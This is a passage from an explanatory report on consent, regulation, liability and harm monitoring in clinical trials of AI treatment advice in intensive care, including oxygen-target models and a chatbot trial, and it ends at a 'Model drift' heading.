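Mega-ROX enrolled patients to compare two oxygen regimens, and REVOLUTION's team will now use those patients' data to refine an AI model. According to ANZCTR, the Mega-ROX investigators planned from the start to share de-identified patient data with researchers whose proposals the trial's management committee approved. Sharing would begin two years after publication. This plan is broad enough to include machine learning, but a family agreeing to an oxygen trial would not necessarily have expected that use.

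Under NEAC's standards, researchers may use information only in the project to which the participant consented, and should mention closely related future studies when they ask for consent. To use identifiable data without specific consent, they must satisfy an ethics committee that the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms, and consider whether there is any reason to think the people concerned would have refused. About three in ten patients in these trials die, so for many records only a committee can decide whether they can be used.

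Withdrawal is also less complete once a patient's data has trained a model. Investigators can delete the record from a database, but that doesn't remove its effect on the model. Retraining without the record would barely change a model built on 40,000 patients, yet it would produce a new version, and the model must stay frozen during the trial. An accurate consent form would tell patients that withdrawal applies to future versions and give the date after which it can't affect the current one.

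Individual consent does not cover everything that matters to Māori. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, holds that data about Māori people, language, resources and environments should be subject to Māori governance because such data can affect whole communities. NEAC's rules partly reflect this view. A committee considering a waiver must weigh benefits and harms to whānau, hapū (groups of related families), iwi (tribes) and Māori communities, and may consider whether researchers consulted the right groups and whether those groups support the use. The Health and Disability Commissioner has also recommended a right to have tikanga (Māori customary practice) taken into account in care.

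For REVOLUTION, that would mean consulting Māori before anyone refines the model on New Zealand records, and agreeing who may use those records later, including companies and researchers overseas. In MRINZ's announcement, Young says the programme aims to ensure that "everyone is treated fairly and equitably". Checking whether it does so for Māori patients requires data on ethnicity and outcomes, which are the records Māori have the strongest reasons to want a say over. Consultation could settle who will see the results for Māori patients, and who can call for the advice to be switched off if it serves them worse.

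## Getting approval: ethics committees, device regulators and responsibility

An ethics committee has to approve the trial before it starts, and a device regulator may have to as well, depending on the country and on what the software does. In New Zealand, the ethics committee may be the only outside body that examines REVOLUTION's model before doctors act on its advice.

### What the committee should ask for

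A protocol for a trial of AI advice should specify the software as precisely as a drug trial protocol specifies the compound and dose, because an ethics committee can't judge the risks of software that the investigators haven't defined.

| Ask for | An adequate answer | Reason to send the protocol back |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A version number, a stored copy, and a rule on who may change it | The protocol promises "the latest version" |
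| Training data | The hospitals, years and kinds of patient, with results for groups that were rare in the data | Nobody has tested the model on patients like the local ones |
| Intended users | Who reads the advice, and with what training | Junior staff will use at night what specialists tested by day |
| Permitted range of advice | A list of possible recommendations, with limits built into the software | The system can recommend any treatment at any dose |
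| Failure plan | What staff do if data are missing, the system is down or the advice looks wrong, and who can switch it off | The plan relies on doctors noticing every error |
| Conflicts of interest | Patents, shares, payments, and who built the model | The developers alone decide whether the advice caused harm |

The range of advice the system is allowed to give matters most. If a model can only choose between two accepted oxygen targets, the ethics committee can work out the worst case without understanding the algorithm. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong when the software can write anything about any treatment, and the main safeguard is then the doctor reading the advice.

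Academic investigators can have a conflict of interest even when they have no money at stake. Young and Semler, for example, are each testing a kind of advice they helped develop. Their expertise is a good reason for them to run the trials, but people who have spent years on a model may be slow to see its faults. The committee can require that clinicians who had no part in building the model judge whether its advice contributed to a death.

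The ethics committee should also ask where the data go. If the model runs on an outside company's computers, the hospital needs a contract that covers how long the company keeps patient records and whether it may train other models on them.

### Guidelines for protocols, reports and chatbots

SPIRIT-AI (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials-AI) is a 2020 checklist for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials-AI), from the same year, is its counterpart for published results. Under both, investigators should state the software version, how staff select and enter the data, how they handle poor-quality data, and how the output contributes to decisions. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small, early studies in live patient care, such as a supervised pilot, and places more emphasis on how staff use the system.

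A committee can use SPIRIT-AI to find gaps in a protocol, but a protocol that satisfies every item can still describe a dangerous system. The scoping review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* notes that these guidelines mainly standardise how researchers describe their studies.

*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) offers criteria for the advice itself. Generative AI means systems, such as chatbots, that produce new text or other content. Of 58 panellists from 12 countries and regions, 42 voted on 24 draft items. An item stayed if at least 70 per cent of the voters rated it necessary. The remaining 21 items fall under six headings: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. A reviewer would check, for instance, whether the advice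 is accurate, states its uncertainty and puts the most urgent action first.

All 42 voters rated accuracy necessary. Only 64 per cent said the same of "alternative options", and the steering committee dropped it because it overlapped with other items. Dropping it seems a mistake, since a doctor who sees a single option has less to weigh it against. The panel included no patients, and 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan. The items are useful questions for a committee, but Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked scores to patient outcomes, so a high score is not evidence that a chatbot is safe.

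### When advice becomes a medical device in the United States

In most countries, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The US Congress exempted some software that only supports a clinician's decision. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which FDA reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

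| Condition | An oxygen model that runs once, at admission |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Probably met, because single readings generally don't count as a pattern. Hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do |
| It works with ordinary medical information | Probably met |
| It supports the clinician's judgement and gives no specific treatment directive | Doubtful if it names one target. Showing both, with the estimated risk of each, would help |
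| The clinician can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it | Doubtful, because few doctors could check such a model's reasoning in the first hours of an admission |

Under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review notes that the agency hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This concession probably wouldn't cover an oxygen model, because investigators justify randomising patients by arguing that both targets are acceptable.

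Urgency is the larger obstacle in intensive care. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the advice and people rely more on automated suggestions when rushed. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. A closed-loop system is also a device, because it analyses signals from a sensor.

The guidance isn't binding, but a sponsor (the person or organisation that initiates a trial) who ignores it takes a considerable risk. If the software is a device that the FDA hasn't cleared for that use, the trial comes under the federal regulation *Investigational Device Exemptions* (eCFR, 1980). An investigational device exemption (IDE) allows a sponsor to test such a device on patients.

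The sponsor's obligations depend on whether the device poses a "significant risk". This category includes devices that support or sustain life, and devices of substantial importance in treating disease, if they could seriously endanger a patient's health, safety or welfare. For these, the sponsor must apply to the FDA and can't start the trial until it approves. For other devices, the ethics board's approval is enough, provided the sponsor explains to the board why the risk is not significant and meets requirements on labelling, consent, monitoring and records. A trial that relies on the emergency exception to consent needs the FDA's approval whatever the device's risk.

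A closed-loop oxygen device would almost certainly count as significant risk. A system that only advises doctors which of two accepted oxygen targets to use is harder to classify, because a doctor can overrule it but the wrong target may still be fatal. A sponsor in doubt can ask the FDA to decide before enrolment begins, rather than risk learning midway that the ethics board's classification was wrong.

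### Europe: two sets of rules

The EU's device regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest class, which could easily include software that advises on life support. In a trial meant to support the marketing of a class III device, the sponsor needs authorisation from each country involved as well as ethical approval. Academic trials that are not meant to support marketing follow national rules, which vary.

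The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Their makers will have to manage risks, document the training data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. For AI in medical devices, these duties will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law amending the Act took effect on 27 July.

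A European trial that starts in early 2028 could therefore begin before the high-risk duties apply and finish after. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so calling a project research does not necessarily exempt it. Device makers had also complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes the outcome for them as only a partial compromise.

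### Britain, Australia and New Zealand

Great Britain has its own device regulations and no equivalent of the AI Act. A manufacturer that wants to test an unapproved device there must give the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency 60 days' notice, and the agency can object. A hospital that builds software for its own patients, with no plan to market it, generally doesn't have to notify the agency, so the research ethics committee does most of the review.

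In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) exempts some decision-support software from its register of approved products. To be exempt, the software must not directly process images or signals from another device, must only support a health professional's recommendation, and must not replace clinical judgement. REVOLUTION's clinicians will enter the data themselves, so its model may qualify. If it doesn't, the usual route is to notify the TGA after an ethics committee has reviewed the trial. The TGA normally doesn't assess the science of trials notified this way.

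New Zealand does not require medical devices to be approved before they go on sale. Suppliers list their products in a government database, and the regulator, Medsafe, can act if one proves unsafe. A 2023 law would have introduced fuller device regulation, but Parliament repealed it before it took effect. The ethics committee is therefore the main check on the software for the 12 New Zealand units in REVOLUTION. The committee would benefit from recruiting a reviewer who can read a model's technical documents, or from paying for an outside report.

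### Software that escapes device review

Hospitals can build a model and use it on their own patients without selling it. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. The EXPRESS model, which runs inside Vanderbilt's own records system, is an example of this kind of model.

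Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on its maker's intended use, and a company can offer a general-purpose chatbot without claiming that it diagnoses or treats anyone. A doctor can still paste in a patient's results and ask what to do. No regulator has to review the chatbot for that purpose first, and the hospital may not know that doctors are using it this way.

Models that keep changing also fit the rules poorly. Most FDA approvals rest on evaluating a fixed product, as the critical care specialist Maurizio Cecconi and colleagues complain in HealthExec's *AI in the ICU*. Freezing the model avoids the problem during a trial, but hospitals will want updates afterwards.

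The FDA took up some of these questions on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the proposed approach would rank a system's risk by how much it does without supervision and by how bad the consequences are if its output is wrong. Developers might have to pass benchmark tests and then confirm the results in clinical settings, with more monitoring after release. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds. A trial that starts soon will have to work with the existing rules.

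### A chatbot at ICU admission

One registered American trial, NCT07293078, tests a system with almost no limits on its advice. It is to randomise 1,000 adults admitted to medical ICUs, beginning with MetroWest Medical Center and St. Vincent Hospital in Massachusetts. For half of them, staff will send de-identified notes, laboratory results and imaging reports to ChatGPT-5 at admission. The chatbot will return a main diagnosis and a ranked list of up to five possible diagnoses, and suggest further information to gather and treatments in order of priority. The admitting team decides what to use.

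Doctors treating control patients won't see any chatbot output. The primary outcome is the share of patients with at least one clinically important error in diagnosis or treatment during the first seven days in the ICU.

*Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* (MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup), a copy of the registry entry, describes the study as "minimal risk". Under US research rules, this means the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations.

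There is a decent case for the label, since every patient gets a normal assessment and the chatbot's suggestions reach the patient only through a qualified doctor. Doctors already look things up, ask colleagues and make mistakes. Yeh and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic errors affect up to 40 per cent of ICU patients, so a second opinion could plausibly prevent more harm than it causes. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised study of 92 clinicians in which those with ChatGPT-4 did better on five complex written cases than those with standard tools alone. The MetroWest group had also found the same model about as accurate as ICU specialists at diagnosing past admissions.

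But the label rests partly on the entry's statement that the study "does not alter standard diagnostic testing or therapeutic options". Although the options may stay the same, the trial can succeed only if the chatbot changes which of them doctors choose, and the investigators plan to ask doctors whether it changed their diagnosis or management. A chatbot that can prevent an important error this way can also cause one, for example by leading a tired doctor to believe that a patient with a bleed needs a blood thinner.

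NEJM Clinician warns that chatbots still confidently invent facts, and the possible advice includes irreversible treatments. The trial is also too small to confirm that the risk was minimal. If 30 per cent of control patients died, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in deaths only if it was at least about eight per hundred patients.

"Minimal risk" is hard to defend for a trial of a chatbot that recommends treatment for critically ill patients, though the trial may still be worth doing. A trial in which the chatbot suggested only diagnoses and safe tests would come much closer to minimal risk. The committee could also require a senior doctor to confirm any treatment that the team would not have given without the chatbot.

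Whether the FDA has to approve the trial depends on whether the device is "significant risk". This is a separate question from whether the study is "minimal risk", which affects review and consent. The software here looks like a device because it recommends treatment for shock and sepsis at admission, but the registry copies don't show an IDE number. The sponsor may have persuaded the ethics board that the device's risk was not significant, and if so, its explanation would be well worth publishing.

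The protocol also gives too little detail about the model version. "ChatGPT-5" is the name of a commercial product that its developer can change or withdraw during the three years of enrolment. The committee should ask for the exact model, the settings and the full wording of the instructions sent with each patient's data.

Copies of the registry entry differ on masking, meaning who is kept unaware of each patient's group. In all of them, the trial is described as "unmasked" in the summary, but the design field in the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup copy lists it as "Double Blind". The copy held by Syfrah and a third, MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, specify that the participant and the outcome assessor are masked. Most likely, the doctors know the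 group, as they must, while patients and the reviewers who look for errors do not.

Reviewers may not stay blinded in practice, because one who finds the chatbot's suggestions in a patient's notes will know which group the patient was in. The chatbot may also lead doctors to write down more possible diagnoses, which could make missed diagnoses look rarer even if care hasn't changed.

The trial may not have begun. It was due to start on 1 January 2026, but on 19 May the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup entry still listed it as not yet recruiting, and the sponsor had not updated the record since December 2025.

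Other teams have started with smaller steps. Seoul National University Hospital has completed a pilot, *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, in which ICU doctors worked some periods with generative AI and others without it. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is the protocol for a test on paper, which aims to recruit 350 clinicians from six American hospitals to see whether they can tell a system's treatment recommendations from those of real doctors. If they cannot, that would show that the advice looks normal, which is reassuring about wild errors but little evidence of whether patients would do better.

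### Who answers when the advice is wrong

Courts have decided few cases about AI treatment advice, so ordinary negligence law is the best guide. Under that law, clinicians must act as a reasonable colleague would in the same position. A doctor who follows a recommendation for an accepted oxygen target has probably met that standard, even if the target turns out to be the worse one for the patient. Following a plainly dangerous recommendation would probably breach it, and the AI's advice would be a poor defence because the doctor's role was to check it.

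Doctors who reject good advice face less legal risk during a trial, because nobody has yet shown that the advice works. If the trial succeeded and hospitals adopted the system, a record that the model had recommended something else could become evidence against the doctor. Even during the trial, some doctors may protect themselves by following advice they doubt or by not opening it, and either would distort the results. The protocol should state that staff may reject any recommendation without penalty, and give them a quick way to record why.

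Provider groups have lobbied the FDA to place more of the responsibility on developers, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is fair for faults in the model, which a doctor can't see, but less fair if the hospital connected the wrong laboratory feed or gave the system to untrained staff. A closed-loop device shifts more responsibility to the manufacturer, because no clinician approves each change, but the hospital still has to maintain the device and respond to its alarms.

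Europe is moving in the same direction. A new EU product liability directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes it easier for injured people to claim against the maker of a defective product without proving negligence.

A trial's sponsor must choose qualified investigators, give them the information they need, monitor the work and report serious unexpected harm. US rules also forbid sponsors from promoting an investigational device as safe or effective, according to the eCFR. In academic trials, one institution may be the sponsor, the developer and the doctors' employer, so the contracts need to specify which insurer pays for each kind of failure.

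Insurance for negligence doesn't help a patient who is harmed when nobody was at fault. In Britain, the National Health Service covers negligence by its staff, but compensation for harm without fault depends on what the sponsor has arranged. US rules don't require sponsors to compensate injured participants. For research above minimal risk, investigators have to tell participants whether any compensation is available, so the risk label in the chatbot trial could also affect whether participants had to be told this.

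New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment injuries without proof of fault, and in exchange the law bars most claims for damages. It covers an injury in a trial if either the patient hadn't agreed in writing to take part, or an ethics committee approved the trial and was satisfied that it was not mainly for the benefit of the product's manufacturer or distributor. REVOLUTION, as a publicly funded trial, should qualify. If a company acquired the model and took over the trial, the committee would have to reconsider who mainly benefits.

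Even a no-fault scheme requires evidence that the treatment caused the injury, and this is very hard to find when an oxygen target was only slightly wrong. Among the ICU-ROX patients for whom the oxygen model favoured the higher target, 32.9 per cent died with the lower target and 19.9 per cent with the higher. If those figures are right and the lower target prevented no deaths in that group, it caused about 40 per cent of the deaths among those who received it. A civil court usually requires a probability above 50 per cent that the treatment caused the death, so each family would lose its case even though the lower target had killed 13 in every hundred patients who received it.

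## Watching for harm while the trial runs

When a patient dies after being given a slightly wrong oxygen target, neither the family nor the staff can tell whether the target caused the death. Trials therefore rely on two safeguards. A doctor can reject a recommendation before it affects the patient, and a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts, compares deaths between the groups as they accumulate and can advise stopping the trial. Doctors catch most gross errors, and a committee can detect a small error repeated over thousands of patients, but both may miss a moderate harm confined to a few hospitals.

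### Do doctors catch dangerous advice?

Developers of advisory systems usually count on the doctor to reject bad advice. For example, the Charité hospital in Berlin is leading a new project to build ICU software that recommends treatment in real time but leaves clinical responsibility with doctors, according to idw's *Intensivmedizin* (2026).

The most realistic test of this safeguard comes from a team that includes several developers of the AI Clinician. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 ICU doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying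 out the recommendation. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (interval 75 to 91) and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports a figure of 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, which includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the advice. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about 13 would have gone ahead if no senior colleague was available, and about six even if one was.

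Doctors in a real ICU would probably catch fewer unsafe doses than the doctors in this study did. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot, and that the doctors were under no time pressure. The doctors also knew that the system had not yet been tested on live patients. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent, so this safeguard is weaker on a night shift with no senior doctor nearby. Two doctors, both junior, gave in when the nurse argued for the unsafe advice.

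Doctors find it harder to deal with poor advice when it isn't absurd. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five specialists had rated the treatments beforehand. The physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1 per cent of the time without AI and 56.3 per cent of the time with a single AI recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8 per cent.

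The physicians did much better than the AI's advice. When the advice was poor, they often improved on it by choosing a neighbouring option, for instance by keeping the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor. But they chose exactly what the AI recommended 26.8 per cent of the time, whereas unaided physicians chose the same treatments 8.0 per cent of the time. This difference was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests that some physicians trusted the AI too readily.

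The model had seemed better than doctors in a test on the records of 6,928 patients. Its estimated advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for patients for whom very different treatments seemed reasonable, the complex cases in which doctors are most likely to want help.

Sivaraman and colleagues also tried changing the display to show two or three options, or a list of treatments to avoid, but neither led to better decisions than no AI. This is inconvenient for developers in the United States, where software that offers several options is more likely to escape device regulation.

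Explanations have done little better. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed 86 ICU doctors the AI Clinician's advice on written cases. The advice alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml when the screen also listed the measurements that had influenced the advice most. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 doctors looked during simulated cases. They looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but not noticeably more at the explanations. A study this small could have missed a real difference, but an ethics committee shouldn't count an explanation as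 a safeguard without better evidence.

### Over-reliance and under-use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

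The size of the error may explain much of this variation. A wrong category on a mammogram can look plausible, whereas the doses in the ICU simulation were plainly dangerous. Advice to aim for the wrong one of two accepted oxygen targets is more like the mammogram error, because it doesn't look unusual.

Training only partly protects clinicians from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a chatbot with deliberate errors in its suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose chatbot gave error-free suggestions.

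Doctors can also use the advice too little. The doctors in the ICU simulation stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, and the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which trust collapsed after users saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Under-use can hide harm as well as benefit, because a trial may find no difference in deaths if doctors ignore most of a harmful model's recommendations. A hospital that then buys the model and presses its staff to follow it would expose patients to a risk the trial did not properly test.

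Experience with a model may not correct over-reliance either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 invented patients in turn. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half much less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they still rated the drug more effective in the "highly sensitive" group.

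In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the rest.

These results are directly relevant to the oxygen model, which also labels patients by how they are likely to respond to a treatment. Vinas and colleagues warn that the task was artificial, because the physicians knew only each patient's label and weren't told whether the AI was experimental. But ICU doctors would face a harder problem in one respect, because the effect they would need to notice is smaller. The drug in the first experiment raised recovery by 50 percentage points, and the physicians still failed to see that it worked equally well in both groups. Doctors relying on experience would not notice the effect of an oxygen target that changes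 the risk of death by a few points.

### Recording what doctors do with the advice

Counting overrides, or decisions to depart from a recommendation, is not enough, because most of them may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose one recommendation in a hundred is unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulation. Out of 10,000 recommendations, they would override 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of overrides would involve unsafe recommendations.

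Staff should record a reason for each override, chosen from a short menu: a measurement is wrong, the patient's condition has changed, a senior colleague disagreed, or the doctor prefers another treatment. If one hospital records ten overrides for wrong measurements in a week, the investigators should look for a faulty sensor or data feed. Ten overrides for preference may all come from one sceptical doctor. The system should also store the treatment the doctor chose, because some doctors adjust a recommendation rather than accept or reject it.

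Clinicians who rely too heavily on the AI may follow its advice even when it is wrong, and records of overrides won't show this. To look for it, the investigators can have independent clinicians review a sample of the recommendations that staff followed, including the most unusual ones. They can also measure how long doctors take to accept each recommendation after it appears. If most acceptances at one ICU take three seconds, doctors there are probably not checking the advice.

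The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess the patient before they see the advice, and pause when the advice conflicts with their bedside findings. An oxygen trial already includes the first step if it records each doctor's intended target before showing the advice. The record also shows which recommendations changed a doctor's mind, which are the cases where the model could have caused harm.

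### The data monitoring committee

A data monitoring committee usually includes specialist doctors and a statistician with no other role in the trial. A trial of AI advice also needs a member who understands how AI models fail. The committee recommends whether the sponsor should continue, modify or stop the trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*. Its members see how many patients have died in each group, but the investigators normally do not. An investigator who knew that the AI group was doing badly might enrol different patients, or quietly discourage staff from following the advice.

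*Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (Hall Render, 2024) explains that FDA regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research under the exception to informed consent. A trial of AI advice that relied on a minimal-risk waiver could therefore legally run without one. Omitting the committee would be a poor decision for any trial in which about a third of the patients will die. A committee can also keep a trial from stopping too soon. The FDA Law Blog notes that a committee's overall view of benefit and safety may allow a sponsor to continue a trial it might otherwise have ended.

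An interim analysis compares the groups before the trial is complete. Each extra comparison increases the risk of finding a striking difference by chance. If the AI has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5 per cent standard once, it has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Applying that standard at five equally spaced analyses raises the chance to about 14 per cent. Committees can limit this risk by using stopping boundaries, which are preset differences at which they advise stopping, and requiring stronger evidence early on.

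Statisticians express these boundaries in standard errors. The standard error measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one by chance. For deaths in two groups of n patients with a death rate of p, it is:

√(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The Haybittle-Peto boundary is the same at every interim analysis, usually three standard errors. If the AI has no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 370 analyses. The standard at the end of the trial stays close to the usual two standard errors. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high and falls as patients accumulate. With K planned analyses, the boundary at analysis k is:

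c × √(K ÷ k)

The constant c depends on K and is about 2.02 for four analyses. The table shows both boundaries for a trial that randomises 24,000 patients individually, with a death rate of 30 per cent.

| Patients per group | Haybittle-Peto boundary, in percentage points | O'Brien-Fleming boundary, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 6,000 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 9,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
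| 12,000 (final) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Haybittle-Peto is easier to explain than O'Brien-Fleming, and it lets a worried committee add an analysis with little effect on the statistics. O'Brien-Fleming makes a very early stop less likely and a late one more likely. For a new AI system, I expect a committee to care most about the first few thousand patients, and Haybittle-Peto protects them better.

Many trials set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, because wrongly stopping for benefit can do more damage. Hospitals may then install a system that doesn't work, and nobody is likely to repeat the trial, whereas if the committee wrongly stops for harm, patients go back to the care they would have had anyway. People can also decide against using a system without firm proof that it kills patients. With a harm boundary of two standard errors, the committee could stop at 6,000 patients per group after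 about 100 extra deaths instead of 150. Over three interim analyses, that boundary would carry roughly a 5 per cent chance of stopping a trial of a harmless system. An early run of bad luck could also end the trial of a useful system, so few committees would want a much lower boundary.

This argument depends on the control group getting usual care. In a trial that assigns patients to one of two accepted oxygen targets, harm from one target counts as benefit from the other, so the boundaries should be the same in both directions.

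A trial need not stop just because its results cross a stopping boundary. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* quotes FDA guidance on trials where the evidence of benefit has crossed the boundary but new safety concerns make it unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In an oxygen trial, that could happen if the AI reduced deaths but more of the survivors had brain damage.

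### How many deaths it takes

Even with a well-designed stopping boundary, many patients can die before anyone stops the trial. The next table assumes a death rate of 30 per cent and a boundary of three standard errors.

| Patients per group | Difference needed to cross the boundary | Extra deaths in the AI group by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 6 points | About 60 |
| 6,000 | About 2.5 points | About 150 |
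| 600 (a tenth of the 6,000) | About 8 points | About 50 |

The last row could be an ethnic group, or patients with one kind of brain injury. If the AI raised this group's death rate from 30 to 37 per cent and had no effect on anyone else, about 42 more of the group would die. Neither the overall comparison nor the comparison within the group would be likely to cross the boundary.

These figures are observed differences, so if the true harm exactly equals the boundary, the observed difference will fall below it half the time by chance. Results also arrive late. If REVOLUTION enrols its 24,000 patients over three years and counts deaths at 90 days, and the data take another month to prepare, about 2,700 more patients will have joined before the committee sees complete results for those already enrolled.

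A stepped-wedge design makes harm harder to detect. In the published example, 24,000 patients provide about as much information as 8,000 randomised individually. If the loss of information were similar halfway through the trial, the 2.5-point boundary would rise to more than 4 points. The committee would also have to decide before each step whether another group of ICUs should start using the model.

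### Signals that come sooner than deaths

Reviewing deaths one at a time rarely shows whether the AI is causing harm. Among 6,000 patients with a 30 per cent death rate, 1,800 would die anyway. If the AI caused 150 more deaths, they would make up about one in thirteen of all deaths, and nothing in the records would distinguish them from the rest.

Reviewing individual cases works when harm follows advice quickly and through an obvious mechanism, for example when a patient bleeds into the brain minutes after a recommended increase in vasopressor dose. Reviewers should therefore focus on sudden deterioration soon after staff follow a recommendation, and on deaths after unusual advice.

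Investigators can also monitor what happens to patients between the AI's advice and any death. Oxygen saturation is the obvious measure for an oxygen trial, because every patient has readings that are available the same day. Suppose 4 per cent of control patients and 8 per cent of AI patients spend more than an hour below a dangerous level. With 1,000 patients per group, that difference is nearly four standard errors, while death rates would have to differ by 6 percentage points to reach three standard errors. But investigators can't use this measure to detect a wrong target that staff follow correctly.

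Software can count extreme advice automatically if the investigators define it beforehand. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four dangerous decisions in sepsis, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, or giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was already high. They found that doctors had made one of the four decisions at about 2.2 per cent of almost a million decision points in old records, and that the original AI Clinician would have done so slightly less often.

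But doctors had left very low blood pressure essentially untreated in 54 per cent of the cases where it occurred. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A flag can therefore mark a deliberate choice, so a rise in the rate of flags is more informative than a single flag. The team retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for these decisions, which cut their number to 12 per cent below the doctors'. That still left almost 19,000, so a live system also needs fixed limits that block such advice.

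Missing inputs are easy to overlook because many models fill a gap with a typical value and produce a recommendation that looks normal. The log should record which values staff entered, which the software filled in, and how often it did so. Silent mode can reveal these faults before the trial, but new ones can appear later, for example if a hospital replaces its laboratory system.

### Model drift

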